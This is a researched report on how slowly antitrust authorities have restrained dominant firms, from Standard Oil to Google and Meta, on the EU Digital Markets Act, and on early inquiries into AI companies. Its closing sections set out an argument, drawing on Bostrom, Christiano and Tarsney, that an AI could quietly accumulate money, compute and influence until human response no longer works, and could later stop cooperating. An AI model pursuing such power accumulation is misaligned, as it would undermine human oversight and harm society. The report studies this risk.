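The table counts a merger review as an official inquiry. It dates public alarm about Google and Amazon to 2017, when criticism of the large platforms spread. For Meta it uses 2018, the year of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, and for Apple 2019, the year of the House investigation.

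| | Google search | Google ad technology | Meta | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm passes two thirds of its market | 2008–2012 | Unclear | Disputed | No | No |
| First official US inquiry opens | 2011 | 2007 | 2012 | 2019 | 2019 |
| Public alarm becomes widespread | 2017 | 2017 | 2018 | 2017 | 2019 |
| Federal agency files the main suit | 2020 | 2023 | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 |
| Remedy takes effect | 2026, under appeal | Unfinished | None, under appeal | Unfinished | Unfinished |
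| Notice delay | 5 to 9 years | Unclear | Unclear | None to measure | None to measure |
| Action delay | 3 years | 6 years | 2 years | 6 years | 5 years |
| Court delay | 6 years | At least 3 years | 5 years, without a remedy | At least 3 years | At least 2 years |
| Response time | 14 to 18 years | Unfinished | No remedy | Unfinished | Unfinished |

The response time for Google search is provisional because the appeals court could overturn Mehta's ruling, which would leave the case without a remedy. If alarm about Google began with the 2011 Senate hearing, the notice delay is 6 years shorter and the action delay is 9 years.

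### Caution or delay?

Some lawyers think the judges were right to hold back. Hughes Hubbard's *Court issues remedies ruling in United States v Google search case*, a law firm's commentary, says the rapid progress of AI made a breakup of Google difficult to justify. The firm is not neutral, since one of its lawyers had joined a brief in the case that it describes as consistent with the ruling. But history gives the argument some support. IBM's hold on computing weakened while the government was still trying to prove its case, and TikTok became a serious competitor to Facebook without help from a court. A judge can start with rules on conduct and tighten them later, but cannot easily reverse a breakup ordered because of a mistaken forecast.

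Critics reply that delay ruled out the stronger remedies. The market around Meta changed before its trial. AI chatbots became popular between the filing of the search suit and the remedy hearing, which gave Mehta a reason to allow payments he knew could weaken his orders. Brinkema was wary of a sale partly because appeals would delay it. The slower the courts are, the more often judges will have such reasons to choose a milder remedy, so a company can benefit from a long case even if it loses.

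There is little sign so far that AI has weakened Google's hold on search. Mehta found in 2025 that chatbots had not removed the need for search engines. ABC News reports that shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, rose 45 percent in the year after his remedy ruling, adding $1.3 trillion to the company's value. Enthusiasm for Google's own AI probably explains much of that rise, but investors do not seem to have expected new competitors or the court's orders to cost the company much.

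The case for caution is strongest for Meta, which faced large competitors by the time of its trial, and weakest for Google's search contracts. The FTC decided in 2013 not to sue over Google's exclusive contracts, and Mehta's ban on them took effect 13 years later. A ban in 2013 would not have required anyone to predict the future of AI.

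## Advance rules for large platforms and early scrutiny of AI companies, 2019–2026

In March 2019 a panel led by the economist Jason Furman told the British government that competition cases were too slow for digital markets. The panel proposed a code of conduct that the largest platforms would have to follow. Similar proposals for advance rules soon followed elsewhere in Europe. Such rules place duties on large firms without requiring proof of an abuse first.

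In an ordinary antitrust case, a company can dispute how the market is defined, whether it is dominant and whether it caused harm, and the market may tip towards it while the case continues. Under advance rules, the legislature decides once which practices to ban, and officials need only show that a company is covered and has broken a rule.

### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's advance rules for large platforms are in the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which applies to companies it calls gatekeepers. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) sets out the size thresholds. To qualify, a company must have had EU revenue of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last year. It must also run a listed type of service, such as a search engine or an app store, that has had at least 45 million monthly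 users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU for three years.

A company above the thresholds can argue that it isn't a gateway between businesses and their customers. The Commission has received 15 such arguments and accepted seven outright. It did not designate Gmail and Outlook, for example, partly because email runs on open standards. It can also designate a service below the thresholds after an investigation, as it did with the iPad's operating system in 2024.

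Gatekeepers have six months after designation to comply. They may not rank their own services above competitors', or combine a person's data across services without consent. They must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere, and make it easy to change default apps. They must also report planned acquisitions, including deals too small for ordinary merger review. This lets officials follow a series of small purchases but gives them no new power to block one.

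By April 2026 there were seven gatekeepers with 23 designated services, according to the European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

| Event | Date | Time since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the law | December 2020 | |
| Law enters into force | November 2022 | 1 year 11 months |
| Commission designates the first six gatekeepers | September 2023 | 2 years 9 months |
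| Their duties begin | March 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| Commission fines Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million | April 2025 | 4 years 4 months |
| Commission fines Google €890 million | July 2026 | 5 years 7 months |

The law has changed some things that users can see. At some companies, more than 45 percent of users refuse to let the company combine their data, and on some consent screens up to 90 percent do. Apple and Google now show people a list of browsers to choose from. Firefox's daily users on Apple devices doubled in Germany and France, and Aloha, a small browser, reported a 250 percent rise in new users. Both browser figures come from the companies that make them, and a small browser can double its users without taking a noticeable share from Apple's Safari.

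Opening up operating systems has gone more slowly. Developers sent Apple just over 100 requests to connect with features of its devices between May and December 2025, and Apple's 2026 compliance report listed solutions for 22. Google had received 57 public requests by March 2026 and had not released a solution for any of them.

The Commission concluded that the law was working and needed no amendment. Howell (2026), in *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*, objects to the Commission evaluating its own law. Google argues that the rules also have costs, because removing direct booking links from its search results led to fewer bookings and less tourism revenue (Rao, 2026, *Google is facing a $1 billion fine over Play Store and Search*). Google has an interest in that conclusion, but users may also lose convenience, a cost that user counts for rival browsers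 don't measure.

### Britain and Germany

Britain's law took effect in January 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can give a company "strategic market status" in a digital activity if it has substantial and entrenched market power there and is large enough. The CMA designated Google in general search in October 2025, after a nine-month investigation and more than six years after Furman's report. After designation, the CMA writes rules for each company and consults on them, instead of applying a fixed list of bans. This should make the rules fit better, but it adds another stage before anything changes.

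Germany acted first, with Section 19a of its competition law, in force since January 2021. The section lets the Federal Cartel Office declare that a company has "paramount significance for competition across markets" and then ban particular practices. Appeals go straight to the Federal Court of Justice, skipping one level of courts. The office designated Google in seven months. Apple fought its designation, and its case took almost four years, from June 2021 to the court's ruling in March 2025.

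### How much time the rules save

The European Commission has acted against Google's search results under both antitrust law and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). Its antitrust case over Google's shopping service took 6 years and 7 months from the formal opening to the 2017 fine. Under the DMA, it opened an investigation in March 2024 and ruled against Google in July 2026, 2 years and 4 months later. On this comparison, the DMA cut the time by about two thirds. The Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) also covers more services than the antitrust case did, including flights, trains and lodging.

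That probably overstates the saving for other conduct. The Commission had already spent years proving that favouring one's own services could be an abuse, and the DMA turned that finding into a general rule. Legislators can't write such a specific rule for a practice nobody has thought of yet. The saving also excludes the time spent making the law. Counted from the December 2020 proposal, the second Google decision took only a year less than the first, although legislators won't have to repeat that work for the next company.

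Designation can be slow for a fast-growing service. Suppose a search engine passes 45 million European users in January 2024 and easily meets the other thresholds. It completes its third year at that size in December 2026. The Commission might designate it around May 2027, and its duties would begin that November, almost four years after it reached that size. Some respondents to the Commission's review complained about this delay for AI services. The Commission can impose a few duties earlier on a company that is likely to become entrenched, which would be a European form of incipiency, but by April 2026 it had never done so.

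Companies also dispute what compliance means. Google's duty not to favour its own services began in March 2024, but more than two years passed before the Commission ordered it to stop within 60 days. Discussion sometimes works better. The Commission closed one case against Apple without a fine after Apple redesigned its browser choice screen, though that still took 13 months.

The DMA doesn't shorten appeals either. Xinhua's *EU fines Google 890 mln euros over search bias, Play Store restrictions* (2026) reports that Google did not lose its final appeal against a 2018 antitrust fine over Android until July 2026. A company usually has to obey a European order while it appeals, so delay matters less than in America, where judges often put a breakup on hold during an appeal. But competitors may hesitate to invest while a court could still reverse the decision.

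Foreign governments can also delay enforcement. The latest Google fine came as Washington was preparing new tariffs, according to Euronews' *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs* (2026). *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?*, by the digital-rights group EDRi, cites unconfirmed reports that the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had held back a finished fine against Google. If the reports are right, a quick legal procedure still had to wait for political approval, much as the 1949 suit against Bell did when the Defense Department intervened.

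### Inquiries into AI companies

AI companies are a test of whether competition authorities now notice possible problems earlier. Developers of the most advanced models need enormous computing power, which many rent from Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These three companies also invest in AI developers and build their own models.

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in July 2019, and greatly expanded the partnership in January 2023. That November, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Microsoft offered him a job before OpenAI took him back. In December 2023 the CMA began examining whether the partnership amounted to a merger. It decided in March 2025 that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had never gained control, so it could not open a merger investigation. The European Commission had started a similar check in January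 2024 and within six months also concluded that Microsoft had not gained control.

Both authorities found only that their merger rules did not cover the partnership, not that it was harmless. A company can gain influence over a supplier or competitor through investments and computing contracts without buying it, just as companies once bought assets to avoid a law on stock purchases.

The FTC used a different power, which lets it demand information without accusing anyone of an offence. In January 2024 it sent orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A year later it reported that the companies' three partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. According to MLex's *US FTC issues report on AI partnerships, investments study* (2025), FTC staff warned that such deals may affect other companies' access to computing power and engineers.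 Lina Khan, by then the agency's chair, said the deals could lock developers in and reveal sensitive information.

The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) explicitly does not assess whether anyone broke the law, so it can't support a conclusion either way. The Lexington Institute's *FTC Investigates AI Collusion* nonetheless says the FTC study found nothing. The FTC's Republican commissioners supported the report only in part. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became chair three days after it came out.

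Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train AI models. In 2020 it agreed to buy Arm, whose designs many competing chips use. The FTC sued in December 2021, before the deal closed, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. Officials could stop this large, public merger in one step, as they had with the Northern Securities railroads. Nvidia's older advantage, its CUDA software, is harder to challenge because developers have written AI programs with it since 2007, and moving those programs to another company's chips takes work. France's competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023 and warned in June 2024 about the industry's dependence on CUDA. China opened an inquiry in December 2024 into whether Nvidia had broken the conditions of an earlier acquisition. Its preliminary finding against Nvidia came during a trade dispute with the United States over chips, so it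 is weak evidence about competition.

European officials have moved fastest where a gatekeeper used an existing product to favour its own AI. In October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from WhatsApp. The Commission opened an antitrust case within two months, and in February 2026 it told Meta that it might order the company to reverse the ban while the case continued. An American judge issued a similar early order against Microsoft in 1997, but an appeals court overturned it.

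| Conduct | Began | First inquiry listed here | Gap | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI | July 2019 | CMA, December 2023 | 4 years 5 months | No merger investigation |
| Amazon's investment in Anthropic | September 2023 | FTC, January 2024 | 4 months | Report in January 2025, no findings on legality |
| Nvidia's CUDA software | 2007 | France, September 2023 | 16 years | Warning in June 2024 |
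| Google's AI summaries in search results | May 2024 | European Commission, December 2025 | 19 months | Case open in April 2026 |
| Meta's ban on rival AI assistants | October 2025 | European Commission, December 2025 | 2 months | Warning of an interim order |

The first gap shrinks to 11 months if it starts with Microsoft's much larger 2023 investment. The Nvidia gap is also misleading, because CUDA gave the company little market power until AI developers began buying its chips in large numbers. Authorities seem to be examining AI companies earlier than they examined Google or Facebook, but few of these inquiries have changed what a company may do.

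Cloud computing shows how long regulators can take to move from scrutiny to legal duties. Amazon opened its cloud business in 2006. The Commission began investigating in November 2025 whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as gatekeepers. In June 2026 it reached a preliminary view that they should, although neither met the size thresholds, according to The News International's *EU names AWS, Azure gatekeepers under Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Chinese news site TMTPost reports that the Commission cited the cost of switching providers and the growing importance of AI tools in how businesses choose a provider. *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission planned to decide in November. It had not done so by December 6, according to *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA* (Pritchard, 2026). Any duties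 would begin six months after a decision.

### Is AI becoming concentrated?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two or more. Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly. Suppose it costs $1 billion to train a model and half a cent to produce each answer, and customers want 100 billion answers. One company can supply them all for 1.5 cents each. If two companies train their own models and split the customers equally, each answer costs 2.5 cents.

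If demand grows to a trillion answers and training costs stay the same, the figures become 0.6 and 0.7 cents, and a second company can survive far more easily. But if companies need to spend ten times as much on training to keep up, the gap between the figures for one company and two is as large as before. Even the larger market would then have room for only a few developers.

Public Knowledge, an American advocacy group, adds that skilled researchers are scarce and that the technology giants already control much of the necessary computing power. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law journal article, considers what would happen if chip or cloud suppliers refused to serve their competitors. As a last resort, it proposes nationalising the supply of computing power.

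Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the comparison with railroads and social media. They argue that a lead in users matters less now that developers compete mainly by building virtual environments in which models learn by doing. This is their reply to one argument, that a company with more users collects more data, which improves its model and attracts still more users. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis for antitrust action yet, since the large platforms compete with each other and with specialised developers.

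There is good recent evidence for this side. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell leading models. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and let anyone download it. Prices have also fallen quickly. In March 2023 OpenAI charged developers $30 to feed its GPT-4 model a million tokens (words or pieces of words). Fourteen months later it charged $5 for a better model. Prices fell under Standard Oil too, but it had no competitors this close once it controlled refining.

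Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't* concludes that predictions of an AI monopoly have run ahead of the evidence. This conclusion is convincing for models but much less so for chips, where most estimates in 2024 put Nvidia's share of the AI chip market well above two thirds. Competition between model developers can even strengthen their suppliers, because every developer needs chips and somewhere to run them. That competition may not last if Google or Microsoft makes its assistant the default for people who already use its products.

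Many respondents wanted the European Commission to enforce the existing DMA strictly, and many others wanted AI services added to the law. A smaller group, including the gatekeepers, said AI was competitive and too new to regulate. The Commission decided to apply the existing duties where they fit. In January 2026, for example, it began specifying how Google must open Android to other companies' AI services and share search data, possibly including with chatbot providers.

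Goldstein and Salib warn that intervention could backfire even if AI companies have some market power, because companies innovate in the hope of extra profit. Patents rest on the same idea. This reasoning justifies letting a company profit from a better model, but not letting it keep competitors away from chips or customers. In the Bell case, other companies patented more once the breakup gave them customers.

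## What the timelines show when set side by side

In each of the six cases below, government lawyers asked a court to break up the company or make it sell a business. They succeeded twice, against Standard Oil and the Bell System. The delays are in years.

| | Standard Oil | Bell System | IBM | Microsoft | Google search | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official inquiry | 1872 | 1913 | Before 1968 | 1990 | 2011 | 2012 |
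| Passes two thirds of its market | 1875–1878 | 1918–1922 | By 1955 | By 1990 | 2008–2012 | Disputed |
| Public alarm | 1881 | 1913 | 1969 | 1997 | 2017 | 2018 |
| Decisive suit | 1906 | 1974 | 1969 | 1998 | 2020 | 2020 |
| Remedy in force | 1911 | 1984 | None (suit dropped in 1982) | 2002 | 2026, under appeal | None, under appeal |
| Notice delay | 3 to 6 | −9 to −5 | At least 14 | At least 7 | 5 to 9 | Unclear |
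| Action delay | 25 | 61 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Court delay | 5 | 10 | 13, without a remedy | 4 | 6 | 5, without a remedy |
| Response time | 33 to 36 | 62 to 66 | No remedy | At least 12 | 14 to 18, provisional | No remedy |
| Longest delay | Action | Action | Notice, narrowly | Notice | Notice or court | Court, of the two known |

The last row depends heavily on when public alarm began. If alarm about Microsoft began in 1994, all three of its delays are 4 years. If alarm about Google began in 2011, its longest delay is the action delay, at 9 years.

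Adding the notice and action delays avoids this problem, because the sum depends only on when the company became dominant and when the government sued. Standard Oil had been dominant for 28 to 31 years by the time of the decisive suit, Bell for 52 to 56, IBM for at least 14, Microsoft for at least 8 and Google for 8 to 12. In the four cases that ended in a remedy, more than half of the response time came before the suit, and for Standard Oil and Bell about 85 percent did.

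Officials usually took longer to decide to act against a company than to find out that it existed or was growing. The decisive suit came 34 years after the first inquiry for Standard Oil, 61 for Bell, 8 for Microsoft, 9 for Google and 8 for Meta. Some of these inquiries were narrow. In 1872 Congress was investigating a railroad scheme, and in 2012 the FTC was reviewing a single purchase. But *Merger Breakups* (Patel, 2020) notes that antitrust agencies had reviewed and cleared nearly every technology merger that critics now want to undo.

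### 145 suits in a century

Kovacic counted 136 federal suits against single firms for monopolization between 1890 and 1989, and 9 more against groups of firms. The government won substantial divestiture in 34 of these 145 cases, or 23 percent. That figure builds on Posner's *A Statistical Study of Antitrust Enforcement* (1970), which found 32 such cases. The count depends on what qualifies as substantial. In a later book, apparently using a stricter definition, Posner found only 24 among 118 completed Justice Department suits.

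Kovacic says monopolization suits often last eight to ten years, and *Economic Theory and Judicial Process* gives an average of eight years for suits to dissolve a company. The six court delays in the table average about seven years, so the famous cases did not spend unusually long in court.

Most of the 145 suits came in three bursts, in 1904–1920, 1937–1956 and 1969–1982. Kovacic finds the same three conditions behind each burst. Officials and judges had been lenient towards large firms for some years, events such as the Depression had turned the public against big business, and there was a respectable theory that breaking up dominant firms would do little harm. In the 1910s this theory came from Louis Brandeis, an adviser to Woodrow Wilson, who believed no American company had ever won a monopoly through efficiency alone. In the 1940s it came partly from economists at the University of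 Chicago, which later became the best-known source of arguments against such suits.

So luck partly determined how long a dominant company went without a suit. Bell's market share passed two thirds around 1920, just as the first burst ended, and IBM's had done so by 1955, a year before the second ended. The second burst began in 1937, which was 16 years away for a company that became dominant in 1921 but only a year away for one that became dominant in 1936.

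In 1989, when many lawyers thought the era of breakup suits was over, Kovacic predicted a limited fourth round by the end of the century. The Microsoft suit came nine years later, in 1998. The suits of 2020 also fit the pattern, because they followed years of lenient enforcement, the Cambridge Analytica scandal and Lina Khan's article on Amazon. Kovacic admits that leniency explains the 1969 burst less well than the other bursts. The three conditions are also loose enough to match many periods, though he did make his prediction before the Microsoft suit.

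Kovacic gives three reasons why these campaigns often failed. The government chose weak cases, the industry changed before the case ended, or a judge found a violation but refused to order a breakup. The FTC's suit against eight large oil companies never reached trial. After eight years of preparation, both sides agreed they needed at least several more years to finish exchanging evidence, and the FTC dropped the case in 1981.

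Kovacic blames some of this on the agencies' incentives. An agency head can take credit for filing a big suit, but winning one takes years of research, and the head will usually have left before that research produces results. Low pay also made it hard to keep good lawyers. In 1989 a new government antitrust lawyer earned $30,000 to $45,000 less than a counterpart at a private firm.

### What the suits achieved

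Scherer reviewed seven well-known monopoly cases involving new technology: Standard Oil, electric lamps, AT&T, cellophane, Xerox, IBM and Microsoft. He concluded that courts can weigh innovation against monopoly, but most cases took "far too long". By the time judges were ready to rule, the industry had often changed so much that the remedies the government first wanted no longer fitted it. Negotiated settlements were the fastest solution. Scherer thinks AT&T and Xerox agreed to theirs partly because they underestimated how much competition would follow.

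He also found that in all seven cases the original product came either from someone other than the eventual monopolist or from a firm that was still small. Once dominant, many of the companies held back new products until a competitor forced their release. This makes it harder to argue that society must accept long monopolies to get new inventions.

Crandall (2001), in *The Failure of Structural Remedies in Sherman Act Monopolization Cases*, draws a different lesson from much of the same history. He collected 336 civil monopolization cases that the government won or settled between 1890 and 1996. About half ended in conduct rules, a fifth in compulsory licensing and 28 percent in structural remedies, which he counts as including limits on what business a firm may do. Only 63 led to divestiture or dissolution. In 43 of those, the defendants had coordinated their prices, and the court might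 only have had to dissolve a trade association. Another 17 concerned mergers. In the remaining three, the government broke up a single firm without either price coordination or a merger being at issue, and one of those firms was Bell.

Crandall examined nine cases for evidence that structural remedies had raised output or lowered prices. He found good evidence only for AT&T, where he thinks a simple regulatory rule would have worked as well. *The AT&T Divestiture* (Crandall, 2007) reports no evidence of higher output or lower prices in 18 of 19 cases. Breakups also need long supervision. In the first eight years of the AT&T decree, the court received 35 to 40 exemption requests a year, and by 1993 the average pending request was about four years old.

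These findings are weaker than they look. Crandall concedes that data are scarce for cases 50 to 90 years old, and failing to find a benefit in poor data does not show that there was none. Studies of prices and output can also miss the effects of invention. Crandall attributes the rise in gasoline prices before and after Standard Oil's breakup partly to a technical limit on how much gasoline refiners could get from a barrel of crude. Burton's cracking process eased that limit, but the Indiana company went ahead with it only after the breakup freed the company from Standard Oil's headquarters. Watzinger and Schnitzer also found evidence that the Bell breakup was beneficial in patents, not prices.

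Much of Crandall's argument is about timing. He says that Standard Oil's breakup achieved little because new oil fields had already weakened the company. That could be a reason to leave such companies alone or to act sooner, but most of the remedies on record came late, so we can't tell from them which is right.

Other critics of Crandall's view say that breakups are less drastic than judges think. Kwoka and Valletti (2022) point out that companies choose to sell or spin off businesses almost as often as they merge. But managers can pick a division that separates easily, which a court cannot always do. Better evidence comes from a 1935 law that forced many gas and electric holding companies to split up. According to Kovacic, many observers thought it showed that large breakups could be done without serious economic damage. One of them, Howard Trienens, who decades later ran AT&T's defence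 against a breakup, called in 1949 for more breakups under the Sherman Act.

*In Defense of Breakups* (Van Loo, 2020) suggests that scepticism about breakups helps explain why the government had not broken up a large company in recent decades. With so few breakups, there is little to study. Even *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, ProMarket, 2023) says there is little evidence about their advantages or disadvantages. Scherer and Crandall had also each worked for one side in an antitrust case, Scherer as a government witness against IBM and Crandall as a consultant to Microsoft.

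### Why the responses were slow

No single explanation fits all six cases. Gaps in the law account for much of Standard Oil's 25-year action delay. There was no federal antitrust law for the first 9 years, and for another 9, between the Supreme Court's sugar ruling in 1895 and its railroad ruling in 1904, prosecutors had reason to doubt that the Sherman Act could be used against a large combination. In the other five cases, the laws that the government eventually used were already in force when the company grew powerful, but the way people read them changed. Lamoreaux describes, for example, a period after the Second World War when courts and agencies worried mainly about market power, before they adopted the consumer-welfare standard. The FTC declined to sue over Google's phone contracts in 2013, and the Justice Department sued over similar ones in 2020, though Congress had not rewritten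 the law in between.

It is hard to prove that a company is harming people who like its products. Kerosene got cheaper under Standard Oil, Bell kept local calls cheap, Microsoft gave away its browser and Google charged nothing for searches. The difficulty of proving harm probably contributed to the long notice delays for technology companies. But customers benefited in some way in all these cases, so it cannot explain why the response to Bell took about four times as long as the response to Google. It also doesn't explain the slow response to Standard Oil after 1879, since a New York committee had already heard extensive evidence against the company by then. Crandall (2016), in *Costly Exercises in Futility*, credits Ida Tarbell's history, published in 1904, with much of the political pressure behind the 1906 suit.

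Political influence mattered more for Bell than for the other companies. The Justice Department sued to break up Bell in 1949, but the Defense Department helped prevent the breakup, and the next suit did not come until 1974. Standard Oil also had powerful friends, but they could not stop Ohio from suing. No one has shown that anything comparable protected IBM, Microsoft or Google before the government sued them.

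A company facing a breakup has a right to see the evidence, call witnesses and appeal, all of which takes time. But under the same law, the government's case against IBM lasted 13 years and its case against Microsoft lasted 4. Much of the difference came from how the judges ran the trials, so a fair case can take far less than 13 years. Scherer thinks judges in technical cases should have an expert on their staff. Judge Jackson tried to appoint one for the Microsoft case, but Microsoft objected to his choice.

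Changes of government have both started and ended cases. The IBM suit lasted through parts of five presidencies before one of Ronald Reagan's appointees dropped it. From 1981 to 1988, the agencies filed only three new suits for monopolization or attempted monopolization, which Kovacic says was the fewest in any eight-year period since 1900. The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the Justice Department's antitrust division also lost funding and staff during the 1980s. By the end of the decade, Microsoft was dominant. Litan and Shapiro attribute much of the revival of enforcement in the 1990s to officials with a more activist philosophy.

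The president's party is a poor predictor of antitrust enforcement, though. Republican administrations filed most of the large suits of the 1970s, and the Google search case has continued through two changes of president.

The agencies were also short of money while Google consolidated its lead. Equitable Growth (2019), a think tank, reports that their funding fell 18 percent after inflation between 2010 and 2018, while the number of merger filings rose almost 80 percent. From 2009 to 2018, the agencies brought an average of 7.5 civil non-merger cases a year, down from 10.8 in the previous decade.

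### How far to trust six cases

These companies are famous because they grew very large before anyone restrained them, which makes responses in general look slower than they were. Suppose ten firms become dominant. Officials restrain four of them after 3 years, five lose their power without intervention, and one stays dominant for 35 years until a court breaks it up. A historian who studied only the last firm would conclude that a response takes 35 years. The average for the five firms that faced a remedy is 9.4 years.

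Some responses were quick. The Supreme Court ruled against the Northern Securities railroad combination 28 months after it was formed. Crandall's list of structural remedies also covers a sardine cooperative in Maine, a group of florists in Illinois and an association of roll bakers in New York. Nobody seems to have measured how long such firms held power before the government acted.

Deterrence leaves even less of a record. Google dropped its advertising deal with Yahoo in 2008 after the Justice Department threatened to sue, but most companies that abandon a plan on their lawyers' advice never announce it.

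The bias can also make responses look faster than they were. A firm that stays dominant for 60 years without facing a suit has no response time, so it would not lengthen the average.

The choice of threshold also affects the results. Bell already had 51 percent of American telephones in 1907, so under Europe's 50 percent guideline the response time for Bell would be at least 77 years.

Four response times are too few for a useful average. The average is about 32 years, using the middle of each range and 12 years for Microsoft, but it falls to 21 without Bell. The cases are also not independent, since Judge Jackson planned the Microsoft trial to avoid a repeat of the IBM case. All six cases are American. The European Commission fined Google over its shopping results three years before the Justice Department sued the company, so some of the delay came from American law and politics rather than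 from anything common to all governments.

The choice of cases can also have political effects. While he was the FTC's general counsel, Kovacic observed in *The Modern Evolution of U.S. Competition Policy Enforcement Norms* that people who shape the history of antitrust enforcement also influence what agencies do next. Whether someone tells the story of Bell or IBM will depend on whether they want more breakups or fewer.

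### Have responses become faster?

Response times fell from 33 years or more for Standard Oil and Bell to about 12 to 18 years for Microsoft and Google. But the two older cases ended in breakups, and the two newer ones in rules on conduct. Courts imposed weaker orders on the older companies long before the breakups. Ohio's Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil's main Ohio company out of the trust in 1892, 14 to 17 years after Standard became dominant. Google's remedy took almost exactly as long. Bell's 1956 decree came 34 to 38 years after the company became dominant.

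The courts have not become steadily faster. The government sued American Tobacco and the explosives maker du Pont in 1907, and courts ordered both companies broken up in 1911. The Corn Products Refining Company lost its case within about three years. By contrast, the government sued Alcoa in 1937, and a judge refused in 1950 to break it up. By then Alcoa had competitors, because the government had sold many of its wartime aluminium plants to Reynolds and Kaiser.

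The time from the first inquiry to the decisive suit fell from decades to eight or nine years, which is the best evidence of improvement. Products also change faster now. Kerosene in 1911 was much the same as in 1875, while 12 years can cover several generations of software.

### Was the delay a mistake?

Waiting has some value if it prevents weak cases. In a paper that models how agencies choose what to prosecute, Posner notes that such cases burden innocent firms, reassure guilty ones and make the law less of a deterrent.

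Suppose ten firms dominate their markets. Six will lose their power before they do real harm. The other four will each cost their customers $1 billion a year until someone breaks them up. Officials will not know which firms are which for another five years. Breaking up one of the six costs $3 billion. Conduct rules cost $0.5 billion for each of the six and halve the harm from the other four.

| Policy | Cost of mistakes | Harm from the four lasting monopolies | Total |
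|---|---|---|---|
| Break up all ten now | $18 billion | None | $18 billion |
| Wait five years, then break up the four | None | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Impose conduct rules now, then break up the four after five years | $3 billion | $10 billion | $13 billion |

Other figures would change the ranking. But waiting helps only while officials are still learning. If officials wait fifteen years instead of five, the four monopolies cost $60 billion, and they know no more than they did in the fifth year.

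IBM and Meta resemble the six firms whose power faded, because strong competitors arrived before either case ended. In three of the other cases, someone in government had identified the problem long before the decisive suit or the main remedy. Ohio's judges ruled that Standard Oil's trust aimed to crush competition, and the federal government sued 14 years later. The Justice Department first asked for a breakup of Bell 35 years before one took effect. The FTC's lawyers advised suing over Google's phone contracts about eight years before the Justice Department sued. Caution can justify some of that time, but officials did not spend most of it gathering the evidence they needed.

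This is easy to say now that we know which warnings were right. An agency that followed every such recommendation would also have brought more cases like the FTC's suit against the oil companies, which cost the two sides almost $100 million by one defence lawyer's estimate. But that suit left the oil companies intact, whereas a mistaken breakup would have been very hard to reverse. The risk of mistakes is therefore a much better argument against early breakups than against early suits.

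## The argument that an AI could accumulate power before institutions respond

The slow responses to large companies can serve as one step in an argument about AI, which has five premises:

1. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any aim, so an AI can gather them without a detailed plan for taking over.
2. Small steps that look lawful meet little resistance.
3. Institutions took years or decades to restrain companies that grew in such steps.
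4. An AI could grow at least as fast as those companies did.
5. Beyond some level of power, a response no longer works.

If all five premises are true, an AI's power could become irreversible while officials are still deciding whether it has done anything wrong. The first premise describes option-preserving accumulation, which means gathering resources that are useful for many ends and keeping choices open, without a detailed plan for using those resources. People do the same when they save money before they know what they will spend it on.

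### Who has argued for it

Writers on AI safety have defended most of these premises, though rarely with antitrust cases in mind. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that intelligent agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, including acquiring resources, an idea he called instrumental convergence. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use extra resources to keep checking that it had made 32.

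The closest source to the whole argument is a blog post, *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019). It suggests that training AI by trial and error may produce systems that try to expand their influence, since doing well in training is a good way to gain influence. At first these systems make money for their owners, give sensible advice and look harmless. People understand the danger in general terms but cannot tell how large it is, and precautions are expensive, so they wait for a clear warning. Eventually society depends on the systems so heavily that it could not recover if many of them failed together. From then on, the systems have little reason to keep cooperating. They might stop during a war or a natural disaster, or the failure might be quieter, with military leaders giving an order that is not carried out.

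Other papers describe a slow loss of control in which no AI has to seek power. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) discusses a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues on "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them in one role after another. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes an "accumulative" risk, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, rather than any one agent's resources, build up and weaken society until a modest shock makes it collapse. Both accounts support the claim that people may respond too late, but offer little support for the claim that an AI would gather power for itself.

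### Would an AI gather resources without a plan?

Suppose an AI has to choose between two paths. The left path leads to one outcome, and the right path leads to a later choice among three others. If we know nothing about the AI's goals, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so there is a 75 percent chance that it should go right. Money is useful for the same reason, since it keeps many outcomes within reach.

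In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) works out this idea for agents that always choose whatever best serves their goals on average. Tarsney finds some truth in it, but also proves that in many situations nobody can say which option gives an agent more power without knowing something about its goals. For example, an AI might have to choose between $10 million and a trusted position advising a government, and either could be more useful. The idea is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about any outcome could achieve whatever goals it has.

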